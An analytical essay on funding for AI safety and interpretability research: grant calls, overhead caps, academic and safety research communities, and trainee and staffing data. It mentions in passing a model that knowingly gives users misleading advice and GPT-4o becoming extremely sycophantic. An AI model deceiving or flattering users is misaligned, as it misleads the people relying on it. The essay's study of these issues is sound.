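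Researchers can also hear about funders through their own discipline. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, sets out open problems and then lists sources of funding, including Coefficient Giving and UK AISI. It probably reaches fewer people than a mass email, but its readers see what the work is like, and may find a problem they enjoy, before they get to the list of funders.

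### What a laboratory could ask for in 2025

A linguist would have found the 300-word expression of interest the most attractive part of the 2025 call. The 2021 call would have required her to write a project description of two to five pages before learning whether anyone was interested. In 2025, Open Philanthropy told researchers to "have a low bar" for applying, even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, and let them send several expressions of interest for different projects. According to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grant search service, Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science and engineering, won two grants through the call.

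The rest of the process was reasonably quick. Open Philanthropy expected to reply to an application within two weeks, recommended sending a full proposal within six weeks of an invitation, and aimed to decide about two months after that. If the linguist had applied on 17 March, a week after the Auburn email, she could have had an answer by about 12 July.

Open Philanthropy also offered start-up packages, the kind of money universities usually give new professors to hire their first students and buy equipment before outside grants arrive. The packages were open to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job, including those who might go into industry instead. This could affect the field for a long time, because a new laboratory has few commitments and its first students often set its direction. An established professor whose students are halfway through doctorates funded by other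 grants cannot change subject so easily.

Someone who only wanted to try the subject could ask for research expenses alone, such as cloud computing, data from human participants or access to companies' models. Graduate students could apply too, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of these requests faster. Cloud computing is generally more useful for interpretability than paid access to a company's model, because that access usually provides the model's answers but not its weights or internal activity. The linguist could rent machines and run her probes on a model with public weights.

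### The arithmetic of overhead

She would also have to get the 10% limit on indirect costs past her university. American universities negotiate overhead rates with the federal government, and these rates are much higher. Griffin (2026), in *The Indirect Cost Rate War*, estimates that a research university with $100 million a year in grants from the National Institutes of Health typically recovers about $55 million in indirect costs. At a rate of 55%, a project with $500,000 of direct costs, such as salaries and computing, would look like this:

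| Overhead rate | Direct costs | Overhead | Total grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit | $500,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 55% negotiated rate | $500,000 | $275,000 | $775,000 |

If the negotiated rate reflects what the project costs the university, the university has to cover the other $225,000 itself. The gap is usually smaller, because federal rates don't apply to some spending, such as large equipment and students' tuition. If those items made up $100,000 of the budget, the university would charge 55% on only $400,000, which is $220,000, and the gap would be $170,000.

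The professor benefits from the limit on overhead. Out of a total grant of $1 million, she could spend about $909,000 on research at a 10% overhead rate, but only about $645,000 at 55%. The funder also gets more research for its money, so only the university has a reason to object.

The 10% limit applies to direct costs, not the total request. Under Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, a request for $110 that includes $10 of overhead is acceptable because the overhead is 10% of the remaining $100, but a request for $100 that includes $10 of overhead is too high because $10 is about 11% of $90. A university also cannot charge overhead on money it passes to a partner. If $200,000 of the linguist's $500,000 went to a collaborator elsewhere, her own university could take only $30,000, which is 10% of the other $300,000.

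Universities are used to foundations setting low limits on overhead. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists limits of 10% for some Gates Foundation grants, 20% for the Ford Foundation and zero for the Grable Foundation. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* sets the same 10% limit for universities as Coefficient Giving. So the limit is unlikely to have surprised a research office, and a large university could probably cover the difference. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, from the American teachers' union NEA, points out that smaller universities tend to lack the endowments and donors that help larger ones cover unpaid overhead. The linguist's university might hesitate for this reason.

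Universities fought hard when the Trump administration tried to impose a similar limit on public money, a 15% cap on indirect costs at four federal agencies. Griffin describes a fight lasting 18 months. Universities probably accept 10% from foundations partly because federal grants at the full rate pay for most of their buildings and staff. A department that relied mainly on philanthropic grants would find the 10% rate harder to accept.

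In 2025, applicants at universities that do not charge overhead on donations could ask Open Philanthropy to treat a grant as a gift instead of a sponsored project. For a sponsored project, a university normally promises the funder particular work and reports, while a gift has fewer conditions and goes through the fundraising office. The applicant would classify the project as academic and state the preference in the proposal. If the grant was approved, Open Philanthropy's staff and the university would agree on the route. If they chose a gift, the university's costs would be the same, but a rule against accepting only 10% overhead on sponsored projects would no longer block the grant.

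### How much of the argument applicants had to accept

Bergal and Beckstead included a section on their view of AI risk in the 2021 call, with a warning that it might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought that understanding this view would help researchers pursue the topics more fruitfully. Applicants did not have to agree with it, but they had to explain how their project would reduce the risks it described, and the call's readers had promised to examine that explanation critically. A linguist who applied would have had to write about models that pursue unintended goals, a subject she had perhaps never considered.

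In 2025 Open Philanthropy made it easier for academics outside the safety community to apply. It advised newcomers to start with the section of its funding call on motivations, but said researchers with settled interests could go straight to the topics. It said only that it "may ask" applicants to connect their proposals to those motivations. It also called the kind of misalignment it was worried about speculative, and described the reasons for expecting it as "plausible (but not conclusive)". A professor who doubted those reasons could still propose a good test of probes.

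The call still opened with the prospect of human-level AI within a decade, which made its purpose clear. In it, Open Philanthropy also mentioned its earlier support for protein design and new methods against malaria, which may have reassured scientists who had never heard of the organization.

The two Schmidt Sciences calls differed more from each other. The Santa Cruz notice for the interpretability call opened with the example of a model that knowingly gives users misleading or harmful advice. A researcher can study that without any opinion about superintelligence, and whether a model contradicts what it internally represents is an interesting question in its own right. One of the three suggested directions was whether more truthful models would improve teams of people and AI systems. In the call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences wrote about misalignment in the most advanced systems and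 overseeing AI with "superhuman capabilities". The linguist could have applied to the interpretability call with her existing interests, but the trustworthy AI call required her to take a more distant possibility seriously.

*Math for AI safety* relies much more on curiosity. It invites mathematicians to choose a problem "whose language already feels like home", reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. It also appeals to their sense of civic duty, but they could work on the problems purely for the mathematics.

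None of these funders made present harms such as bias a main reason to apply. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, pointed out in Overthink's *Episode 101* that people had worked on such harms for many years before that community existed. Her examples include hiring software trained mostly on the CVs of white men from elite universities, and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. In Open Philanthropy's texts, bias was mainly a convenient test case. Olah used it to explain why polysemantic neurons hinder an audit, and the 2025 guide used it to compare steering with prompting. An expert on bias could have contributed to either kind of work, but only by presenting her subject as practice for a different problem.

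*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats safety and ethics as separate traditions that often share terms but differ in motivation and scope. It places interpretability on the safety side, as a way to audit opaque models. A researcher on the ethics side may therefore do very similar technical work without thinking a safety funding call is meant for her.

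Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, advises the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) to "diversify away from AI safety" if it wants more of his smartest colleagues to join. He thinks interpretability is valuable as science and has already improved models, but has not come close to making AI safer. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit in the model.

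This advice suits a field that wants more members, and it may well be right about academics' tastes, but it is less useful to a funder whose aim is safety. Open Philanthropy had worried since 2017 about paying people for work they would have done anyway, and a call that never mentioned risk would attract more such people.

### Two communities studying the same models

The linguist might also wonder whether her work counted as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. The narrow technical use requires research to find causal mechanisms inside a model, while the broad technical use includes any description of a model's internals. People also use the term culturally, either for research by the community that grew up around AI safety and Olah's work on circuits or, more loosely, for all interpretability research.

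Her probes fit the broad technical meaning, but they would fit the narrow one only if she also tested whether the model uses the information they find. She does not belong to the safety-linked community because she trained in the older one that meets at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. She would fit the loosest meaning if she started using the label, as many of her colleagues have.

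The 2022 interpretability awards went mostly to academics from outside the safety-linked community. Probably the best-known result connected with them is ROME, Meng and Bau's method for editing facts in GPT. Even this work caused confusion over what counted as mechanistic. The same paper introduced causal tracing, which used a technique now known as activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda, in his popular 2022 guide to the field, credited the technique to the paper and counted it as mechanistic, but did not count ROME.

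The communities had formed separately, partly because they published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all, fearing that the results would help others build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers did not know that the mechanistic community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

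When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, the older interpretability community complained that much of the work repeated earlier research. Belinkov wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi of Cornell said the ability reported in another result was probably not new. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had funded Artzi's work on human feedback, but this did not stop him from publicly criticising the community the funder favoured.

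The complaint matters in practice because a newcomer who learned the subject from the forums could easily repeat a mistake that language researchers had learned to avoid years earlier. Those researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and had developed controls for this. Open Philanthropy evidently knew some of this older work by 2025, because its guide included a check for probes taken from that work, which compares real labels with random ones.

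Mechanistic researchers reply that reverse engineering a network is slow and often qualitative, while academic reviewers tend to want benchmark scores or user ratings. A supervisor who cared about a student's career might reasonably have advised against it. They also say "reinventing" is too harsh a word, because people who work through a small problem again sometimes learn something new. Nanda accepted part of the criticism at a 2023 panel organised by language researchers, conceding that his community's growing interest in general machine learning conferences had not extended to the specialised venues for interpreting language models. ACL's restrictions on sharing papers before review had also put people off, and it has since relaxed them.

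The split shows signs of narrowing. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety non-profits, and from Harvard, MIT and King's College London. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) deliberately uses "mechanistic interpretability" broadly, to include earlier and parallel work on language and vision. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of safety publications, found that researchers with credentials from both universities and companies connect the two. Such researchers may therefore do more to narrow the split than any agreement about terms.

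Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the mechanistic community with most of the field's new popularity, but they warn that the alignment community might one day lose interest in interpretability, and that some generous funding would go too. A professor who had hired doctoral students with that money would have to find another way to pay them.

### Suspicion of the safety community

David Krueger of the University of Montreal said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared the feeling to being suspicious of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A linguist could therefore find a grant from a safety funder slightly embarrassing among colleagues, whatever its terms. The stigma has probably faded, since Saphra also called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

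Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they did not know how to write a machine learning paper or had no time. The usual defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. This is a fair reason to post results early, but it does not explain why researchers don't submit them for review afterwards. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

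Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. If they are right, a funding call both pays for research and draws academics towards the community's beliefs about what matters.

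Ahmed made related criticisms on the Overthink podcast, saying that much of the community's research appears on forums without peer review. She also said that philanthropists had helped create a $20 million pool at the National Science Foundation, and that it carried these ideas into institutions poorly prepared for them. The programme's first round gives little support to that last point, because the NSF chose the projects itself and, if anything, turned the funder's concerns into more conventional engineering.

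Peer review in computer science may not satisfy these critics either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the special issue of *First Monday* in which Ahmed and colleagues published their study. In their introduction to the issue, Burrell and Metcalf argue that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

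The safety community has said little in response to the study. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, the few comments were mostly about how hard the text was to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the argument itself. It accepts that a close-knit community that relies on trust and reputation may end up thinking alike, and proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials and let others verify their claims. The code would help an outsider such as the linguist check a result from the forums. It would have less effect on the choice of research topics, because funders could follow every rule and still consult only people they already knew.

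## Whether funding drew newcomers to interpretability

Most newcomers to AI safety are younger than the linguist and have no laboratory or university salary. An unusual number have chosen interpretability. In June 2023, for example, people finishing ARENA, a course in engineering skills for safety research, completed 16 projects, 14 of them on interpretability. Less than two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had opened its first funding call that included interpretability by name, so money may have influenced their choice.

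### How many people work on interpretability

In September 2025 an analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, then estimated how many full-time staff each had working on it. The active organisations had about 620 in total. The analyst put each organisation in one category. The ten under interpretability had 122 staff, about 20% of the total, and only the miscellaneous category was larger. The evaluations category, which covers tests of what models can do, had 100.

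The 20% figure may be too high, because the analyst counted all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, and some of them work on other things. Without Anthropic, the share drops to 14%. The figure may also be too low, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have had interpretability teams whose members would appear under other headings. The list is weakest on universities. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out that it gave the centre 10 staff when the number was closer to 18, and that some academics work on safety without belonging to any safety organisation. The list would leave out those academics, including the linguist.

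MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. Its winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 participants. Drew, Kidd and Vaughan's *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024) reports that 52% of the cohort's final talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. In the previous cohort, only about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, compared with a third on evaluations and demonstrations, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*.

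By summer 2026, interpretability was one of several large subjects. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) covers 34 research streams, each with its own mentors. The eight on interpretability attracted 604 applicants, compared with 699 for 11 streams on dangerous capabilities and 627 for 13 on control and oversight. Many people applied to more than one subject, so these numbers don't show which they preferred. They also exclude Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection and has worked with about 60 participants over the years, according to MATS.

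| Group | Date | Interpretability's share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | June 2023 | 88% | Final projects |
| MATS | Summer 2023 | About 20% | Final projects, mechanistic interpretability only |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 52% | Final talks |
| Safety organisations | September 2025 | 14% to 20% | Technical staff, without and with Anthropic |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 24% | Research streams, without Nanda's |

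Interpretability's share was therefore unusually large mainly among people in training, and mainly in 2023 and early 2024. Among people with jobs, it was large but not extraordinary.

### Interpretability's share of the money

The main funders do not seem to publish their spending by research topic. The best estimate for Open Philanthropy is in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), which sorts the public grants by subject, mostly from their titles. Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical safety grants between January and late October 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and several other subjects.

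Grants labelled as interpretability made up at most 32% of the total. Two grants from 2024 were clearly for interpretability, $1,095,017 for Bau's laboratory and $737,000 for Geiger's group, and together they made up about 7%. The true share was probably nearer to 7% than to 32%, because that 32% also had to cover many other subjects. But sorting grants by title would miss an interpretability team inside an organisation that received general support.

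Interpretability's share of Open Philanthropy's technical grants was probably small in 2022 as well. The first call's five interpretability recipients probably received at most $5 million, or 8% of the $62 million in technical grants, excluding evaluations, that Open Philanthropy made that year. Other interpretability grants would raise this share a little.

Interpretability's share of trainees exceeds these limits, although its share of jobs is well within them. More than half of the winter MATS cohort's talks featured interpretability, which probably received well under a third of the largest funder's technical grants. Newcomers who chose a subject only for its funding in 2024 would have gone into evaluations.

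For scale, the next table gives one set of estimates of all AI safety spending, including policy work and training as well as research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
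| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

These add up to about $540 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, but the figures are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 estimate for Longview assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of either total is for interpretability. The largest grant that partly covers it, the $160 million for Resolution, also covers several other kinds of theory.

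These totals do not include AI companies' spending on their own researchers. In the 2025 list, 69 of the 122 people under interpretability worked at Anthropic or Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Neither company depends on philanthropic funding calls.

### Why a newcomer might choose interpretability

A funder could draw people to interpretability by paying for training, even without labelling the grant as interpretability funding. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund MATS, reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that graduates of the mentorship programmes it supports have contributed to interpretability, among other subjects. MATS chose its mentors first and then looked for participants to suit them. Drew and colleagues explain that the number of places depended on how much money MATS could raise, which depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors.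 If funders liked interpretability mentors, there would be more places in interpretability, and students who wanted to work on AI safety but had no particular area in mind would apply where there were places.

Funding could well have drawn newcomers to interpretability because the field was so small. MATS had about 60 participants when the whole field had perhaps 500 technical researchers, and MATS staff worried about steering the field by accident. Some funders wanted to steer it. A member of Open Philanthropy's technical team wrote in *New roles on my team* that the team aimed to "build thriving fields in high priority research areas".

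A call can also influence people who never apply. One person who advises others on moving into AI safety uses Open Philanthropy's 2025 call to find experiments for them to try or prepare for. A student choosing a doctoral subject may see a large call as a sign that the field will have jobs in five years.

The opposite explanation is that people entered the field because they liked the subject, and funders followed. An invitation to a study group on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* lists the attractions of mechanistic interpretability: it is tractable, easy to teach, publishable in ordinary scientific venues and easy to start. In 2023, for instance, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him their progress, whereas someone who wanted to study human feedback might first have to recruit and pay participants.

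Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote the critique that the study group discussed, had seen this attraction as a teacher. He found that even fairly unpolished introductions to interpretability engaged his students more than carefully prepared classes on AI risks, so he taught interpretability early in his course. He recalled that he had come to the field himself because he wanted to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning.

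Data from MATS fit his account. An applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by at least one interpretability stream, with other skills held constant. The odds ratio was about 1.2 for control and oversight and 0.9 for dangerous capabilities. Interpretability mentors evidently valued mathematical skill much more than the others did. Mathematicians may also prefer interpretability, since people usually like work that rewards what they are already good at, but these data don't prove it.

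Money may instead have mattered most after people arrived, because participants need a salary once a training programme ends after a few months. Among MATS participants in winter 2023–24, almost every reported obstacle to a safety career became less common over the programme, but more people mentioned funding at the end than at the beginning. By then it was the second most common obstacle, after a thin publication record. Forty-two of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, and 30 were successful. If so, people like Joseph Bloom would have discovered interpretability anyway, but many would have had to leave it when their savings ran out.

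### Growth while the grants were shrinking

Interest in interpretability began before the calls. Language researchers held a workshop on it in 2018, and *Zoom In* was published in 2020. The line of research that Olah described in the 2021 call already had admirers and published results.

The timing of later growth also counts against the idea that people followed the grants, because most of the ten interpretability organisations in the 2025 list started while Open Philanthropy's technical grants were falling. One dates from 2021, two from 2022, one from 2023 and six from 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* shows these grants, excluding evaluations, falling from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

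A grant awarded in 2022 could still have been paying a student in 2024, so the effect of the cuts may have come later. Open Philanthropy had not necessarily lost interest either, since for a time after November 2022 it had only one person working mainly on funding technical research projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. But he also wrote that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. This suggests that the field did not have large numbers of well-prepared people waiting for money.

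People who founded organizations in 2024 may have raised money from other sources. Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, and companies could raise money from investors. The fall in one funder's grants is therefore good evidence that its calls were not driving the growth, but weaker evidence that funding in general was not.

The share of trainees in interpretability fell because MATS changed which mentors it chose. After the winter of 2023–24, it decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and that it would choose more mentors in evaluations, oversight and control. The next cohort had about 90 participants and 40 mentors, which MATS described as its broadest selection up to then. Interpretability fell from 52% of talks to 24% of streams by 2026. These measures are not quite the same, but the fall is large, and it happened while total funding for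 AI safety was rising quickly. A reader of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* had already argued that a cohort's interests depend on the programme and how it selects people. Whoever picks the mentors can probably change what newcomers study more easily than a funder can by publishing a list of topics.

### Comparison with honesty, human feedback and evaluations

In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy named five recipients under interpretability, compared with eight under truthful and honest AI and seven under human feedback. Two years later, interpretability featured in more than half of the talks at MATS. If the call had drawn newcomers to its topics in proportion to its awards, interpretability should not have drawn the most.

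It is harder to establish that the other two topics failed to attract people. Neither has its own category in the 2025 list, and a researcher who studies honesty in chatbots would probably be counted under language model safety, which had 82 staff. Training with human feedback had also become normal practice at AI companies, so someone could take it up as an ordinary engineering job without being counted as a newcomer to safety. The comparison also involves very few grants, and their sizes are unknown.

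Evaluations are a better test of whether newcomers follow money because the sums were much larger. Evaluations received about $19 million of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, and by 2026 more people were applying to MATS streams on dangerous capabilities than to those on interpretability. This is consistent with newcomers following money, but evaluations and demonstrations already made up a third of MATS projects in summer 2023, before those grants, and MATS later chose to add mentors in the subject. Half of the evaluation staff in the 2025 list worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, on government salaries.

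Grants to professors seem to have influenced newcomers less than jobs and training places did. This would also explain how interpretability could do well on modest grants, since Anthropic was hiring and several training programmes had interpretability mentors.

Newcomers may also have chosen interpretability because it gives beginners quick feedback. When MATS published its figures for summer 2023, one reader worried that participants were concentrating too much on projects with clear feedback and neglecting more speculative ideas. Someone replied that the mix reflected the kind of research MATS was meant to support. If the reader was right, no reasonable grant would have made truthful AI as popular as interpretability, because it is hard to tell after ten hours whether a new idea about honesty is any good.

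### What participants and grantmakers report

In the MATS survey that Drew and colleagues describe, 35% of former participants said they would have come without a stipend, as did 30% in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). The others in the first survey would have needed about $3,500 a month on average, compared with the $4,800 that participants received in winter 2023–24. Software engineers in Berkeley, where MATS took place, usually earn far more than either amount. People who accept that kind of pay cut are not coming for the money, but most of them needed some stipend to come.

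Even the participants who said they would have come without a stipend were counting on free housing, food and an office, which also required funding. They answered after the programme, when they knew how valuable it had been, and MATS could not survey the people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

The winter participants also told MATS what they would have done otherwise. About 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor, and 21% would have had a job at a technology company that did not work on alignment. So the programme brought some people into safety and helped others improve at work they would have done anyway. The published answers do not separate interpretability from other subjects.

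One reader of Segerie's critique said that Olah's writing and a podcast with Nanda were the biggest influences in getting them to think seriously about interpretability in 2023. The reader did not mention a grant or a funding call. This is only one person, and people may not like to admit that money influenced them, but the account fits the view that interpretability spread through good explanations.

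A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made a much stronger claim for the effect of funding, writing that a colleague who handled interpretability and theory had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The grantmaker had presumably seen the applications, which outsiders have not. But the claim was made in support of an appeal for new grantmakers to join the team, so the grantmaker had a good reason to make the job sound influential. The researchers were not listed, so nobody outside the organisation can check the claim.

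The appeal gave one detailed example. Jason Gross, a researcher, had asked for $10,000 for computing, and after several conversations the grantmaker gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something more ambitious. They later founded a company in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs. Both say they very probably would not have aimed so high without the grant. This is decent evidence that a grant can change what people attempt, though it concerns a different subject.

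Even if the claim about dozens of researchers is true, it may not explain why newcomers chose interpretability. Bau and Fong already worked on interpretability when they won their 2022 grants. A grant that persuades such a person to work on safety adds an interpretability researcher to that field without making interpretability more attractive. Belilovsky, who previously researched how to train networks, is a better example of a newcomer to interpretability, but there are few others like him on the public record.

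Evidence that money kept people in the field is also mixed. In a survey by MATS (2026), 18 of the 20 respondents from its 2023 and early 2024 cohorts had received funding since the programme, and 18 of the 20 were at AI safety organisations, but there were hardly any unfunded people to compare them with. In the two most recent cohorts, only 7 of 33 respondents reported funding, yet 32 of the 33 were still at safety organisations. They had had less time to win grants, and MATS counted blank answers as no funding. Even so, it seems that newcomers can remain in the field without a personal grant if an organisation pays them a salary.

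Both groups chose to answer the survey, and people who had left AI safety were probably less likely to do so. The 2024 alumni survey had similar limits, with answers from 46% of former participants. Of those who answered, 29% were doing alignment research independently, which usually means living on grants or savings. One wrote that short-term grants had proved too stressful.

### The complaint that too many people came

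In August 2023 Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. He cited the ARENA projects and reported that students at three recent training camps had all begun with an interest in interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons, which are short research contests, had drawn about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

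Segerie thought that many of these people would have reduced risk more by working on something else, such as the technical questions that AI regulation depends on. He wanted researchers spread more evenly across research areas because it was so uncertain which research would help. He also worried about people who did not get in, because MATS's interpretability streams were among its most competitive and he had seen rejected applicants lose their motivation.

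In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Neel Nanda wrote that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed his application task so much that it convinced them to pursue research. People who gave up in disappointment would have been less likely to write to him, so applying may have encouraged some people and discouraged others.

The person who ran the ARENA course thought Segerie had misread the projects, which were meant to give people engineering experience and practice at working in a group, and that many participants picked interpretability because they had spent weeks around people who worked on it. Afterwards, some participants thought more highly of mechanistic interpretability and others less, while their opinions of technical safety research had mostly improved. If this account is right, the 88% in the table is a poor guide to what those people did next.

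One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* wrote that interpretability was almost the only area where junior researchers could work productively. They argued that even if the results were useless, its endless supply of puzzles would teach people to do technical research. This is a good reason to train in interpretability, but not to spend a whole career in it. The argument also depends on people moving on from interpretability, but in the alumni survey, an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who continued with research.

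Richard Ngo defended interpretability research as the best hope for a principled understanding of how AI systems work, and compared demands for a clear use to asking for a list of electricity's uses before anyone understood it. But he accepted, based on Segerie's numbers, that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described the company's interpretability research as mainly a bet on new tools that other safety methods could use. Potts, the Stanford professor, accepted that caution about over-investing may be reasonable, but thought cautious people should still hope somebody else takes the risk.

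Segerie gives stronger evidence that interpretability was popular than that its popularity did harm. To show that too many people had chosen the field, he would have needed to know what the last few to join achieved there and what they would have achieved elsewhere. He later softened several of his criticisms, partly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He maintained his criticism about diversity, but was pleased that ARENA, MATS and the training camps had broadened what they taught.

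He thought interpretability was crowded because the subject itself attracted people and because teachers, including him, sent too many students towards it. He did not blame funders for this. Another reader suspected that a few organisations and individuals had an outsized influence on where newcomers ended up. If either is right, a funder who wanted fewer people in interpretability would have achieved little by removing it from a call, and more by paying for mentors in other subjects.

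### Records that could settle the question

Funders could learn much more by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be very similar apart from the money, so a difference in their later careers would probably be due to it. The calculation is simple:

effect = share of narrow winners still in interpretability − share of narrow losers still in interpretability

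In an invented example, 24 of 40 applicants who narrowly won funding are still working on interpretability after three years, compared with 16 of 40 who narrowly missed it. The estimated effect would be 20 percentage points (60% − 40%), but the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, so there might be no effect. With 160 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be about 11 points, and the result would be fairly convincing.

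No single programme in this history has published decisions on that many borderline cases, but several could pool their records. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down 12 of the 42 MATS participants who applied to it in early 2024. The Alignment Project rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants. In 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people.

MATS would be an especially good place to start because luck probably decides many of its admissions near the cutoff. When MATS (2026) reviewed its selection process, it found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the differences in how mentors later rated participants. MATS already surveys the people it accepts, but it would also need to follow those it rejects.

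Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who were narrowly rejected would understate the effect of having any funding, because some of the rejected applicants would find money elsewhere. It would also show only whether funding keeps people in interpretability. Someone who changed subjects because of a call but was narrowly rejected would be grouped with the unfunded applicants, even though the call had drawn them in.

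To measure how many people a call attracts, a funder would have to compare people who heard about it with similar people who did not. Auburn's computing staff received an email about the 2025 call, and staff at some other universities presumably did not. A researcher could count how many people in each group began publishing on interpretability over the next few years. The comparison would be much more reliable if Open Philanthropy had randomly chosen which universities to email, which would have cost it almost nothing.
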